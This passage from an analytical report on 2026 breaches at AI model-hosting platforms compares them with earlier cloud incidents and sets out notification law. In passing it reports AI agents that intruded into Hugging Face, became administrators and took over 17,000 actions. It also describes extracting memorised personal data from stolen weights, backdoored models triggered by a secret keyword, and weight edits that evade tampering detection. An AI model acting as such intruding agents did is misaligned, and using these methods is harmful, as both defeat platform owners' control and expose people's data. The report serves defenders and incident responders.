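Noor and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the model and adds random noise. With it, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79% to 47% in one model and from 87% to 74% in another. Many customers would not accept that loss for every model, but the protection may be worth it for one trained on medical records. The customer has to make this choice before training, since nobody can add the protection to a model that has already been stolen.

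Those tests used models with one or two billion parameters, and the attackers could only ask questions. A thief with the weights can also train the model further. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which this kind of training made ChatGPT reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles. More training doesn't always bring old data back. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), researchers could extract 76% of one category of a programming model's original training data, files that mostly hold data, but only 19% after fine-tuning. But a thief looking for personal data would choose training that exposes it.

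The owner can run the test that Noor and colleagues ran, because the owner has both the model and the training data. The owner should try to extract people's details from the model, since the statistical scores researchers often use to measure memorisation were poor at predicting which items could be extracted. They scored between 0.54 and 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Anyone whose details the owner extracts is clearly at risk. Everyone else is safer, but the thief may try methods the owner hasn't. If the intruder also took the training dataset, the owner can skip the test and treat everyone in it as exposed.

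### What hashes and signatures prove

The cryptographic hashes that attestation uses to check software can also check model files. Changing even one of the 1.12 trillion bits in the example model completely changes its hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to construct another file with the same hash. An owner who recorded the hash before a breach can recalculate it afterwards, and if the two match, the file is the same.

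Comparing the hashes proves little if the earlier hash was stored on the breached platform, because an intruder who can replace the model can usually replace the hash too. The owner needs a copy of the hash that was made before the intruder got in and stored somewhere the intruder could not reach.

Signing a model's file hashes makes it less important where they are stored. The signing program lists every file in the model with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, and the owner signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signed list can stay on the platform because an intruder who changes it can't produce a valid new signature without the private key. This protection fails if the platform also holds the private key or if the customer accepts anyone's signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild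 West of ML* shows a tool that requires the person checking to state whose signature they expect.

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped develop a common format for these signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the format.

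A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since the key's holder signed it. It doesn't show that the model is safe, since an owner can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. Old signatures also remain valid, so an intruder could replace the current model with an earlier version that has a known weakness. The customer can catch this by checking the running version against a record of which version should be running.

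Hosts commonly compress models to a half or a quarter of their size to serve them more cheaply, so the file that runs is often not the file the owner signed. The compressed file has a different hash, so to check it, someone has to repeat the compression from the signed original and get exactly the same result. Liu and Tsai, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), examined 198 of the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in a popular compressed format and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly.

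The problem seems fixable. For four repositories that disclosed most of their settings, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing ones and reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found one software setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tried, with almost no effect on quality. A host that used such a setting and recorded the rest could let customers check the compressed copies too. (Watermarks like the one Brown and colleagues tested complicate this, because a copy with its own mark also has its own hash. The host would have to record and sign each one.)

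### What "no evidence of tampering" requires

Hugging Face reported after the July intrusion that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. The strength of such a statement depends on which files the host checked and what it compared them with.

A check for tampering has to cover everything that affects a model's answers. An intruder can change the model's behaviour without touching the weights by editing the template that arranges each prompt or by swapping an adapter. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that current checks cover the model file but not the libraries and drivers it runs on. A host should therefore check the main model, adapters, settings and inference software separately, including copies already loaded on its machines.

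A matching hash shows only that the file is intact now. An intruder could have altered it on Saturday and restored it on Sunday, and anyone who downloaded it in between would still have the altered copy. To rule this out, the host needs a log of every change to the file since the intruder's earliest possible access, stored where the intruder could not edit it.

A customer can avoid relying on the host's own report by downloading the model and calculating the hash on its own machine. Downloading a 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes over a gigabit connection. But a host that is still compromised could supply the correct file for download and run a different one. Attestation can reduce this risk by proving which software and files a machine loaded.

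If nobody recorded a hash in time, a popular public model can still be compared with copies that people downloaded before the breach. For a private model, the only other copy may be the owner's. Without that copy, investigators can only look for signs of tampering in the model itself, which is much less reliable. When Liu and Tsai tried to detect changes to compressed models statistically, random edits to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation, and a carefully targeted edit escaped detection altogether. Test questions can also miss tampering, because an altered model may misbehave only when it receives a secret keyword, as Wiz's model did at Hugging Face.

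A model owner who has kept a clean copy can restore the model without knowing whether the intruder altered the version on the platform. Once the host has rebuilt its machines, the owner can upload the clean copy, and the host can delete the old one after saving a sealed copy for the investigators. This takes minutes or hours, and it works even if the host's logs are incomplete. It doesn't help anyone who has already used or downloaded an altered version, so the host still has to find out whether the model was altered.

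## How conventional cloud services handled comparable breaches

Apart from the models, a model-hosting platform stores much the same things as other cloud services: customers' data, customers' keys to other companies' systems, and powerful keys of its own. Intruders and researchers gained access to these in conventional clouds long before the breaches of 2026. Comparing some of those cases with the AI breaches they most resemble helps show which of the AI hosts' problems come from AI.

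### Cosmos DB and Replicate: flaws that researchers reported

Cosmos DB is a database service in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Wiz has broken through the separation between customers there twice, and has also done so at Replicate.

Wiz's first finding, which it named ChaosDB, was a flaw in Jupyter Notebook, a feature that customers used to explore and chart their data. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, a customer could get from their own notebook into other customers' notebooks and take the primary keys to those customers' databases. Anyone with a primary key can read, change and delete the data until someone replaces the key.

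Wiz reported the flaw on 12 August 2021, and Microsoft switched the feature off for everyone within 48 hours. That prevented further key theft, but any keys already taken would still work. Microsoft could not replace customers' keys itself (SiliconANGLE, 2021), so on 26 August it emailed more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers and asked them to do so.

Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about which customers needed to be emailed about the flaw in Azure Cosmos DB's Jupyter Notebook feature. According to Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021), the company emailed customers who had actively used notebooks, or created an account, between 7 and 13 August, when Wiz was doing its research. Wiz thought this was far too narrow, because the flaw had existed for at least several months. The feature had also been on by default in every new account since February,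 so a customer who never used it could have had a key stolen in the three days before it switched itself off.

Microsoft relied on its logs, which it had searched for Wiz's activity and for similar activity in the past, but it did not say how far back the search went. It told customers who got no email that there was "no evidence any other external parties had access" to their key. Customers could check their own database logs for unfamiliar addresses only if they had already turned those logs on. CERT-EU, the security team of the EU institutions, urged customers in *Security Advisory 2021-045* (2021) to review all past activity in their accounts. Wiz seems to have had the better argument, because replacing a key takes a customer little effort and a stolen one could have given someone access to the whole database for years.

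A flaw in the same feature the following year led to a stronger finding of "no evidence". Microsoft (2022) reported that the flaw appeared on 12 August, that it fixed the flaw worldwide on 6 October, two days after learning of it, and that its log search covered the whole period between those dates. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to guess a random 128-bit number within an hour. Even at a billion guesses a second, the chance of hitting a particular session in that time would have been about 1 in 10²⁶, and the attempt would have flooded the logs. Customers could judge the finding for themselves because Microsoft gave the dates and described what an attack would have looked like.

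Microsoft gave much less information about CosmosEscape, which Wiz reported on 20 November 2025. Cosmos DB translated queries in one of its languages into program code, which it ran under restrictions. According to Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, a gap in those restrictions let a query run commands on the gateway, the shared service that passes customers' queries to their databases. The gateway could use a signing key to fetch the primary key of any Cosmos DB account, including accounts on private networks and those behind Microsoft Teams and Copilot. Replicate had made a similar mistake on a smaller scale, since the process next to each model held a password to a queue of many customers' requests.

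Microsoft blocked the way in on 22 November 2025 but did not finish removing the signing key until July 2026. Wiz disclosed the flaw publicly on 30 July, 252 days after reporting it. Some practitioners thought this was slow. One commenter in InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) replies that the gateway had used the signing key to fetch each account's own key before forwarding requests, so Microsoft had to rebuild how a huge running service checks credentials.

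Keeping quiet until July is easier to defend for Microsoft than for SAP, whose customers could have protected themselves by replacing their keys. If anyone had copied Microsoft's signing key before the block, they could probably have used it to fetch a Cosmos DB customer's new key as easily as the old one. Once Microsoft removed the signing key, though, a new primary key would have locked out anyone who had stolen the old one. Microsoft instead told customers they needed to do nothing, because extensive reviews of its access logs had found only Wiz's activity.

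InfoQ points out that neither company has said when the flaw first appeared or what period those logs covered. Microsoft also published neither its own advisory nor a CVE, a public identifier for a specific flaw. Two years earlier, in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft had promised CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Either Microsoft did not rate this flaw as critical, which would be surprising because it exposed every database on the service, or it did not keep its promise.

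| | Replicate, 2024 | ChaosDB | CosmosEscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz's report | Mid-January 2024 | 12 August 2021 | 20 November 2025 |
| Way in blocked | 2 February | Within 48 hours | 22 November |
| Deeper repair | 20 February | Feature still off at disclosure | July 2026 |
| Direct message to customers | None mentioned | 26 August | None mentioned |
| Public notice | 23 May | 26 August | 30 July 2026 |
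| What customers received | A detailed technical account | Instructions for replacing keys | A statement that they need do nothing |

Microsoft closed the entry point much faster than Replicate did both times, but Replicate finished its deeper repair within about five weeks. A large company can put more people on an emergency, though a hasty redesign could also disrupt far more customers and products. Replicate also gave its customers a fuller explanation than Microsoft did, while most of what is public about CosmosEscape comes from Wiz.

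### CircleCI and Vercel: secrets that customers had stored

CircleCI automatically builds and tests software for its customers. It stores keys to their other accounts so that it can publish the finished software, and intruders found similar collections of keys at Hugging Face Spaces and Braintrust. CircleCI (2023) gives an unusually exact timeline of how intruders stole its customers' keys.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
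|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Malware infects an engineer's laptop |
| 22 December | The intruder copies customers' secrets |
| 29 December | A customer reports suspicious activity on GitHub, a code-storage service |
| 31 December | CircleCI starts replacing all customers' GitHub tokens |
| 4 January 2023, 16:35 | It closes the engineer's access |
| 4 January, 18:30 | It cuts nearly all staff off from production systems |
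| 4 January, 22:30 | It has replaced every production machine that might have been exposed |
| 5 January, 02:30 | It emails customers and publishes a warning |
| 7 January, 07:30 | It finishes replacing the GitHub tokens |
| 13 January | It publishes its full report |

CircleCI took about a week to first notify customers, compared with one day at Braintrust. On 31 December it was worried enough to start replacing every customer's GitHub token, but it didn't yet tell customers that their other secrets might be at risk. At that point it knew of only one stolen token, which could have leaked from the customer's side. But the intruder already had every customer's secrets, and the other secrets kept working for five more days.

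Another customer might have alerted CircleCI sooner. *Supply chain security incident at CircleCI* (Moisset, 2023) describes a security engineer who had left a decoy Amazon key in his CircleCI account. Somebody used the key on 27 December, two days before the report that started CircleCI's investigation.

The data stolen from CircleCI was encrypted, but the intruder also took the encryption keys from a running program. The company therefore told every customer to assume that all their stored secrets were compromised and to replace them. The warning went out at 6:30 on a Wednesday evening in California, and some customers complained about the hour. Zuber (2023) replied in *CircleCI security alert* that the company had put speed first. He was surely right, since waiting would have left those secrets in use for another night.

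CircleCI's first message told customers to check their logs from 21 December, and its full report changed the date to the 16th. The first date was wrong but did little harm, because the intruder copied the secrets on the 22nd and is unlikely to have used them before then. Hugging Face's 2024 notice gave no start date, and even an approximate one would have helped its users more.

CircleCI then wrote a program to list every secret an account had stored, so that customers could replace them. It added a date to many of the secrets so that customers could confirm they had changed each one. It also opened its audit logs, which record activity in an account, to customers on free plans. Amazon emailed CircleCI's customers lists of the Amazon keys that might have leaked. CircleCI's program missed secrets belonging to projects that customers had renamed or deleted elsewhere, so the company had to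 improve it in March.

Even with this help, the work was slow for a large customer. The UK Ministry of Justice finished on 1 February, nearly four weeks after the warning, according to its *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023). The department had found that parts of its system shared accounts, so it decided to replace every secret in the system, starting with those CircleCI had used directly.

CircleCI, like Braintrust, depended on its customers to report misuse of the keys at other companies. By 13 January, fewer than five had done so. That number includes only customers who looked and reported back, so the true figure may well be higher.

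The web-hosting company Vercel had a comparable breach in April 2026, which began at one of its suppliers. According to Trend Micro, malware infected Context.ai, a maker of AI tools, around February. The attacker used that access to take over a Vercel employee's Google account, got into Vercel's systems from there, and read customers' environment variables. Vercel (2026) says the attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that stops anyone from reading a value after the customer saves it.

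Vercel contacted the customers whose variables it knew the attacker had taken and told them to replace those credentials immediately. Its public bulletin advised everyone else to treat unmarked variables as potentially exposed. This wider advice was useful because a broader log search later found a few more victims. Like Zuber, Vercel warned that deleting a stored key doesn't disable it, which matters to customers who close their account after a breach.

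Vercel's wider search also found some accounts that appeared to have been broken into for unrelated reasons, and the company told their owners. It posted dated updates on a single page and closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after the first update listed there. It never said how many customers were affected or when it detected the intruder, so the time from detection to first notice can't be calculated. For Hugging Face Spaces, that time can't be determined to the day either.

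Of the four companies, Braintrust warned its customers soonest, and CircleCI gave the most help with replacing keys. The type of service seems to have had little effect on either, since customers have to do the same work whether the stored key opens a database or an AI model.

### Microsoft's email service and Hugging Face: stolen signing keys

When Hugging Face lost a signing key in July 2026, a thorough public study of such a loss already existed in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private experts, questioned Microsoft and 19 other organisations.

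In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the US Cyber Safety Review Board links to China, began reading email using access tokens it had forged with a key that Microsoft created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this kind that year, after manual replacement contributed to a major outage, and nothing alerted its staff that an old key was still valid. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's business email accept it too. The group got into mail at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

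#### A log that cost extra

The State Department noticed the breach before Microsoft did. Its security staff saw unusual activity on 15 June, and the next day they got several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule checked a log of which programs were opening people's mailboxes. The staff called Microsoft on 16 June.

Microsoft supplied this log only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it was also a victim. Commerce could then switch on the better logging, but this recorded only activity from then onwards, so the department had to rely on Microsoft for what had happened earlier. Microsoft first dated the theft at Commerce to 21 June, but later logs showed that the intruders had been in since 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same difficulty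 checking what Microsoft told it about British victims.

The dispute over charging for logs followed quickly. Eric Goldstein of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called the practice "a recipe for inadequate visibility" in Help Net Security's *Thanks Storm-0558! Microsoft to expand default access to cloud logs*. In Microsoft's defence, the mailbox log is enormous, and the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. The State Department had spent three years learning what normal activity looked like, and its detection rule had raised false alarms before. Many smaller customers would have missed the intruder even with the log.

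Customers cannot buy past logs after a breach. The Board sensibly recommends that providers record all access to customers' business data, including their own access, keep the records for at least six months and charge nothing extra for them. Customers may still have to pay someone to analyse the records.

Microsoft gave way on much of this. In July 2023 it announced that it would give standard customers more types of logs and keep them for 180 days instead of 90, according to Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*. Redmondmag's *Expanded Microsoft Purview Audit Capabilities* (2023) noted that this was still less than the premium service CISA was recommending, which kept logs for a year. CISA later announced that federal agencies would get the expanded logs whatever their licence. Ordinary customers were due to get the mailbox log in mid-September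 2024, according to a message from Microsoft, 15 months after the State Department discovered the breach.

In this intrusion, the type of log mattered more than how long Microsoft kept it. The State Department detected the group about a month after the first known activity, on 15 May, so 90 days of retention would have been enough. However, the Board heard that the intrusion could have begun earlier, because Microsoft had based that date on logs it normally kept for 30 days.

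#### Containing it and counting the victims

Microsoft at first assumed the group had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. On 26 June it realised the tokens were forged, and by the next day it had cleared its systems' stored data so that nothing derived from the key would work. (The Board's timeline dates the key's cancellation to 24 June, before Microsoft realised this, and doesn't explain the order.) By 3 July Microsoft had also fixed the flaw in its business email and replaced other signing keys. The intruders switched to phishing almost at once, which suggested the repair had worked.

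The victims were easier to count because the key was old. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every token that carried its signature was a forgery. Hugging Face was still using its stolen key, so real and forged tokens would have looked alike. A provider can tell them apart if it records each token it issues and rejects any that aren't on the list. Google rebuilt its identity system to work largely this way after an intrusion in 2009, and the Board recommends the approach to other providers.

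Hugging Face detected its intruders itself and much sooner, apparently within two days of their becoming administrators. This may be partly because they were easier to notice. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in a few days, most of them useless, while Storm-0558 chose a small number of valuable mailboxes and sometimes connected from servers near its targets to blend in.

Hugging Face also worked out how the agents had reached its key. Nine months after the discovery, Microsoft had investigated 46 theories about how Storm-0558 got the company's key and still did not know. This matters to customers because a company that doesn't know how an attacker got one key can't be sure that the next one won't be stolen the same way.

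#### Notices that looked like spam

Microsoft told a British organisation on 19 June that it was a victim, three days after the State Department's call, and told the Commerce Department seven days after the call. It began notifying individuals by text message, email and pop-up around 4 July, and published its first account of the breach on 11 July. Some people took the notices for spam and ignored them. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it without using the link, but did not learn that anyone had accessed his account until the FBI contacted him about a month later. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it could identify.

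Customers could easily mistake an AI host's breach warning for phishing, because phishers also send unexpected emails after well-publicised breaches urging people to replace their keys immediately. A host can make its warning more believable by repeating it inside the customer's account, which the customer can reach without following a link. For the most serious cases, the Board wants victims to receive a phone alert like the ones police use for missing children.

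Microsoft was also slow to correct itself. In a post on 6 September 2023, it said the group had most probably found the key in a file saved when a system crashed. Soon afterwards it realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key. It told the Board so in November and the public in March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had argued that the errors were "not material". The Board reasonably disagreed, since customers who believed the post would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the cause. The Board asks providers to correct significant errors promptly. Hugging Face changed its July timeline within about a week but did not mark the change.

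### Mixpanel and Fireworks: breaches at a supplier

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* (2025) says it detected a smishing (text-message phishing) campaign on 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had got in and exported a dataset. The dates can both be right if Mixpanel noticed the messages a day before the export.

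Mixpanel logged everyone out of the affected accounts, replaced the credentials it knew were compromised, blocked the attacker's IP addresses and reset all its employees' passwords. It also reviewed its logs of exports from those accounts.

| | Mixpanel and OpenAI, 2025 | Fireworks and Notion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier detected the breach | 8 or 9 November | Probably 24 October |
| Supplier first told its customer | Date not published | 2 November |
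| Customer received the stolen dataset | 25 November, after 16 or 17 days | 8 November, after 15 days |
| Customer told its own users | From 26 November | From 9 November |
| What users received | The types of data taken, and a warning about phishing | A link to their transcripts |

The waits for the Mixpanel and Fireworks datasets were almost the same length, although Mixpanel's task looks much easier. Its data consisted of names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details, all linked to user accounts. Fireworks had to find real conversations, with no names attached, among tens of thousands of files on development machines. The lack of labels on the prompts may therefore not explain all of Fireworks' delay. Neither Mixpanel nor OpenAI has said why the Mixpanel dataset took over two weeks.

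Labels helped OpenAI afterwards, since it could write to the addresses in the file. Its users also had less to do than Notion's because the dataset contained no passwords or keys. OpenAI told them they did not need to change these but should watch for convincing fake emails. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers.

On 19 December, 23 days after its notice, OpenAI corrected its description of who was affected. The notice had mentioned only users of its developer service, and the correction added a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI says it had written to everyone affected at the start, so the correction mattered mostly to people who had read the public page and concluded they were safe. OpenAI put the date and the old wording at the top of the page, where returning readers would see them.

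SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* notes that OpenAI published more about the breach than Mixpanel did. In its much shorter notice, Mixpanel gave no number of customers and no types of data, and it wrote that anyone it had not contacted directly was not affected. This statement was addressed to the companies that use Mixpanel, but a developer with an OpenAI account could have read it, heard nothing from Mixpanel, and wrongly felt reassured. Suppliers would do well to say that affected people may hear from a different company.

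### What customers can see for themselves

A customer that doesn't want to rely entirely on the provider's account of a breach needs some evidence of its own and a reliable way to learn when to examine it.

| | Microsoft | CircleCI and Vercel | AI hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 180 days by default for standard audit customers since the change. Cosmos DB's logs only if the customer switched them on | CircleCI opened audit logs to everyone after its breach. Vercel has an activity log | Hugging Face asked users to review account activity. Notion needed Fireworks to supply the stolen data |
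| Direct warnings | Azure's portal, plus texts or emails if the customer sets them up | Email, and at CircleCI also its forum and social media | Email at Braintrust and OpenCode. Hugging Face promised direct contact |
| Public bulletins | A searchable guide to flaws, and blog posts | One page each with dated updates | Fireworks updated its October bulletin a month later. Hugging Face published a timeline |
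| Outside review | The Cyber Safety Review Board, for the 2023 intrusion | Investigators the companies hired | Investigators Fireworks hired. Two outside groups studied the Hugging Face intrusion |

Logs of a customer's own users are the easiest to provide but often the least useful. In the early-October breach at Fireworks, the intruder used Fireworks' internal credentials, so logs of what Uber's or Notion's staff did there would have looked normal. The Board's demand that logs include access by the provider itself addresses this problem. Few customers could interpret every entry, but one that saw the provider's staff account open an old dataset in the middle of the night could at least ask about it.

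CircleCI's customers could search up to 30 days of its audit logs, but Zuber advised them to concentrate on the systems that their stolen keys gave access to, because an intruder would use the keys there.

Microsoft has the most developed system for delivering warnings. Its *Understanding service health communications for Azure vulnerabilities* describes messages that appear in the customer's Azure account, usually with a list of the machines or databases that need attention. If Microsoft can't tell exactly who is affected, it may notify an approximate group of customers and explain how to check whether they are. Most AI hosts' notices have left customers to work out which of their projects need attention, although Cursor, which is a customer of one such host, gave its administrators a list of keys.

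Azure addresses security notices to roles instead of named people. Anyone allowed to view the affected account can read most of them, but only administrators can see those that concern a whole organisation. Unlike a named contact, this system keeps working when an employee leaves. However, customers get texts and emails only if somebody has set them up. Otherwise, a warning may sit unread in the portal over a weekend. Small AI hosts could cheaply get the benefit of role-based notices by asking each customer for a shared security address and testing it once or twice a year.

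Microsoft sends these messages only to customers who have something vulnerable or need to act. CosmosEscape potentially exposed every database on the service but required no action, so under that rule nobody would have received one. Ordinary status pages can also miss a breach, because they mostly report whether a service is running. CircleCI and Fireworks both kept running while intruders copied customers' secrets.

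How far an independent audit can make up for a provider's vague statements depends on what the auditors check. The US government's FedRAMP programme assesses cloud services before federal agencies use them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the government's requirements did not consistently demand sound handling of signing keys or access tokens, which is where Microsoft failed. Customers of an AI host that has passed an audit should therefore ask whether the auditors tested the separation between tenants and the protection of the host's most powerful keys.

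A review after a breach can reveal what customers have no means of discovering. The Board got Microsoft to acknowledge that its public explanation was wrong. The outside studies of the Hugging Face intrusion did not go that far. The Board also wanted CISA to check with the major cloud providers each year which protections they used, and to publish their answers and the names of any that refused to answer. The same treatment would be reasonable for hosts that hold thousands of companies' prompts and keys.

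### AI, age and size

Many problems at AI hosts have also occurred at conventional cloud services, so AI is unlikely to be their main cause. AI hosts run untrusted code that looks like data, but so did Cosmos DB when it turned queries into programs. CircleCI stored keys that were as attractive to attackers as Braintrust's. A supplier took more than two weeks to hand over a stolen dataset, whether or not it contained prompts.

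Some differences seem to come from AI. A prompt can contain almost anything, so Notion's users had to read their transcripts to know what they had lost, whereas OpenAI could describe Mixpanel's data in six short lines. Copied weights have no close equivalent in the conventional cases; stolen source code is the nearest. Thieves can also turn stolen AI keys into money unusually quickly, but those keys are just as valuable when stolen from a conventional service such as Vercel.

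Size and age account for much of the contrast with Microsoft. Microsoft could block a flaw in two days, assign teams to 46 theories and build a warning system that few young companies could afford. But it had designed its system for personal accounts more than 20 years earlier and had never automated the replacement of that system's signing keys. Google benefited from its age because it had rebuilt its defences after an earlier intrusion. Hugging Face's overly broad permissions and long-lived credentials look more like the habits of a fast-growing company than a problem peculiar to AI.

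CircleCI, Vercel and Mixpanel are fairer comparisons for most AI hosts because they are closer in size. The AI hosts did not do noticeably worse than these companies. Braintrust warned customers faster than CircleCI, and Fireworks took about as long as Mixpanel to hand over the stolen data. The comparison with CircleCI is imperfect because its breach came more than three years before Braintrust's, and intruders in 2026 had better tools for finding and testing keys.

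The few cases chosen here can't show how often any of this happens. The comparison includes only breaches for which someone published enough dates, so it omits companies that told nobody or never noticed their intruder. The sample is also too small, since it is clear who noticed first in only three of the conventional intrusions. Customers raised the alarm at Microsoft and CircleCI, while Mixpanel detected its own breach. Even if those three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all breaches that customers notice first would run from about 9% to 99%.

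## Who must be told, by whom and how fast: law and contracts

The companies described so far took between a few hours and several weeks to warn their customers, and for much of that time they may not have been under any legal deadline. Whether a model-hosting provider has to tell anyone about a breach, and how soon, depends mostly on what the intruder took and on whose behalf the provider held it. The law is strictest about personal data, and the owner of a stolen model that contains none usually has to rely on its contract with the provider for notice.

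### Customers and individuals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives processors and controllers different duties. Under Article 33(2), a processor that becomes aware of a breach of personal data must tell the controller "without undue delay", but the regulation sets no deadline in hours for this notice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, recommends prompt notice, with further details as they emerge. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), the processor only has to establish that a breach occurred before notifying the controller, not assess how dangerous it is. If the breach affects many customers, the processor must inform each of them.

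Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people concerned, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, for example of identity theft. The threshold is high partly to protect people from "notification fatigue". An employee who asked Notion's assistant to shorten a press release is probably not at high risk, while one who pasted in a medical letter may well be. The employer must judge the risk, although often only the employee remembers what was in the text.

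A host can be a processor for some of the stolen data and a controller for the rest. ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Privacy Policy* reproduces a clause in which Fireworks says it may "function as a service provider for other businesses" and refers people to those businesses' privacy notices. That describes its work on Notion's conversations. But Fireworks presumably decides how to use its customers' billing contacts, which would make it the controller of those records. The early-October intruder reached both billing information and customers' datasets, so Fireworks may have had the duties of both a controller and a processor.

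Proper encryption can remove the duty to notify. The EDPB considers a risk to individuals unlikely if an intruder copies the encrypted data but the key is safe and the company still has its own copy of the data. The company must reconsider if it later learns that someone took the key. CircleCI's intruder took the keys along with the data, so this exemption would not have applied.

In the United States, state laws govern most notices to individuals. California's Civil Code requires a business to tell residents if someone has acquired certain unencrypted details about them, such as a name with a driver's licence number, or an email address with its password. Since 1 January 2026, the business must send this notice within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach or learning of it from someone else. It may take longer if the police need it to wait, or to determine the scope of the breach and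 secure its systems. A company that holds the data for another business must tell that business immediately after discovering the breach.

Whether Uber met the limit may depend on when the count starts. Its California notice is dated 10 November, 28 days after Uber found that the intruder had taken drivers' details and 32 days after Fireworks first warned it. Only the first count is within the limit, though the exception for determining the scope of the breach might cover the difference.

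California's list of protected details is also much narrower than the GDPR's definition of personal data, which includes any information about an identifiable person. A stolen prompt in which someone describes their divorce would be personal data under the GDPR if it identified them, but California would require notice only if the prompt also contained something on the state's list.

The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law that takes effect through each member state's legislation, applies whether or not a breach involves personal data. It covers cloud computing providers with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and balance sheet, including foreign ones that offer services in the EU. A model-hosting platform probably counts as a cloud provider, since the directive's explanation of the term includes software that customers use over the internet. Under Article 23, the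 provider must, where appropriate, tell customers about a significant incident that is likely to harm the service they receive. If customers face a significant threat, the provider must also tell them what they can do about it.

After a theft of keys, the duty to explain what customers can do is the more useful of the two, because an intruder can copy keys without interrupting the host's service. Its weakness is that the deadline is again only "without undue delay".

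### Authorities

A controller must report a personal data breach to its national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The report must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records were involved, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about them. The controller can supply missing facts later. A controller that reports late must explain the delay.

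The EDPB notes that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. Failing to report a real breach can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and the authority can treat poor security as a separate offence.

Controllers with an establishment in the EU normally report a cross-border breach to one lead authority. A controller without one has to report to the authority in every country where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them. The rule covers 30 countries, three of them outside the EU, so a small American host could have to report in all 30 within three days if its breach affected people in all of them. The EDPB also suggests that a controller name its processor if the processor caused the breach and serves many other controllers. This would let an authority connect cases like Uber's and Notion's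 well before the public could.

The EU is considering relaxing these rules. The European Commission's proposed "Digital Omnibus" would require reporting only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk, rather than any risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It supports both changes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The 72-hour rule therefore still applies.

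The reform also aims to reduce duplicate reporting. Companies currently report cyber incidents under several laws, including the GDPR, NIS2 and a separate law for finance, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Commission wanted a single EU entry point, with the motto "report once, share many". The Council prefers one entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Council's approach would help a company that operates in one country more than one with customers across the EU.

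Under NIS2, the provider must send its national cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. A 2024 EU regulation defines when an incident at a cloud provider is significant. One test is whether a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data connected with the service. The theft of a customer's prompts, keys or model appears to meet this test.

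The United States has passed a similar law but has not put it into effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require companies in important sectors to report substantial incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, where it remained on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, most private companies report only if they choose to.

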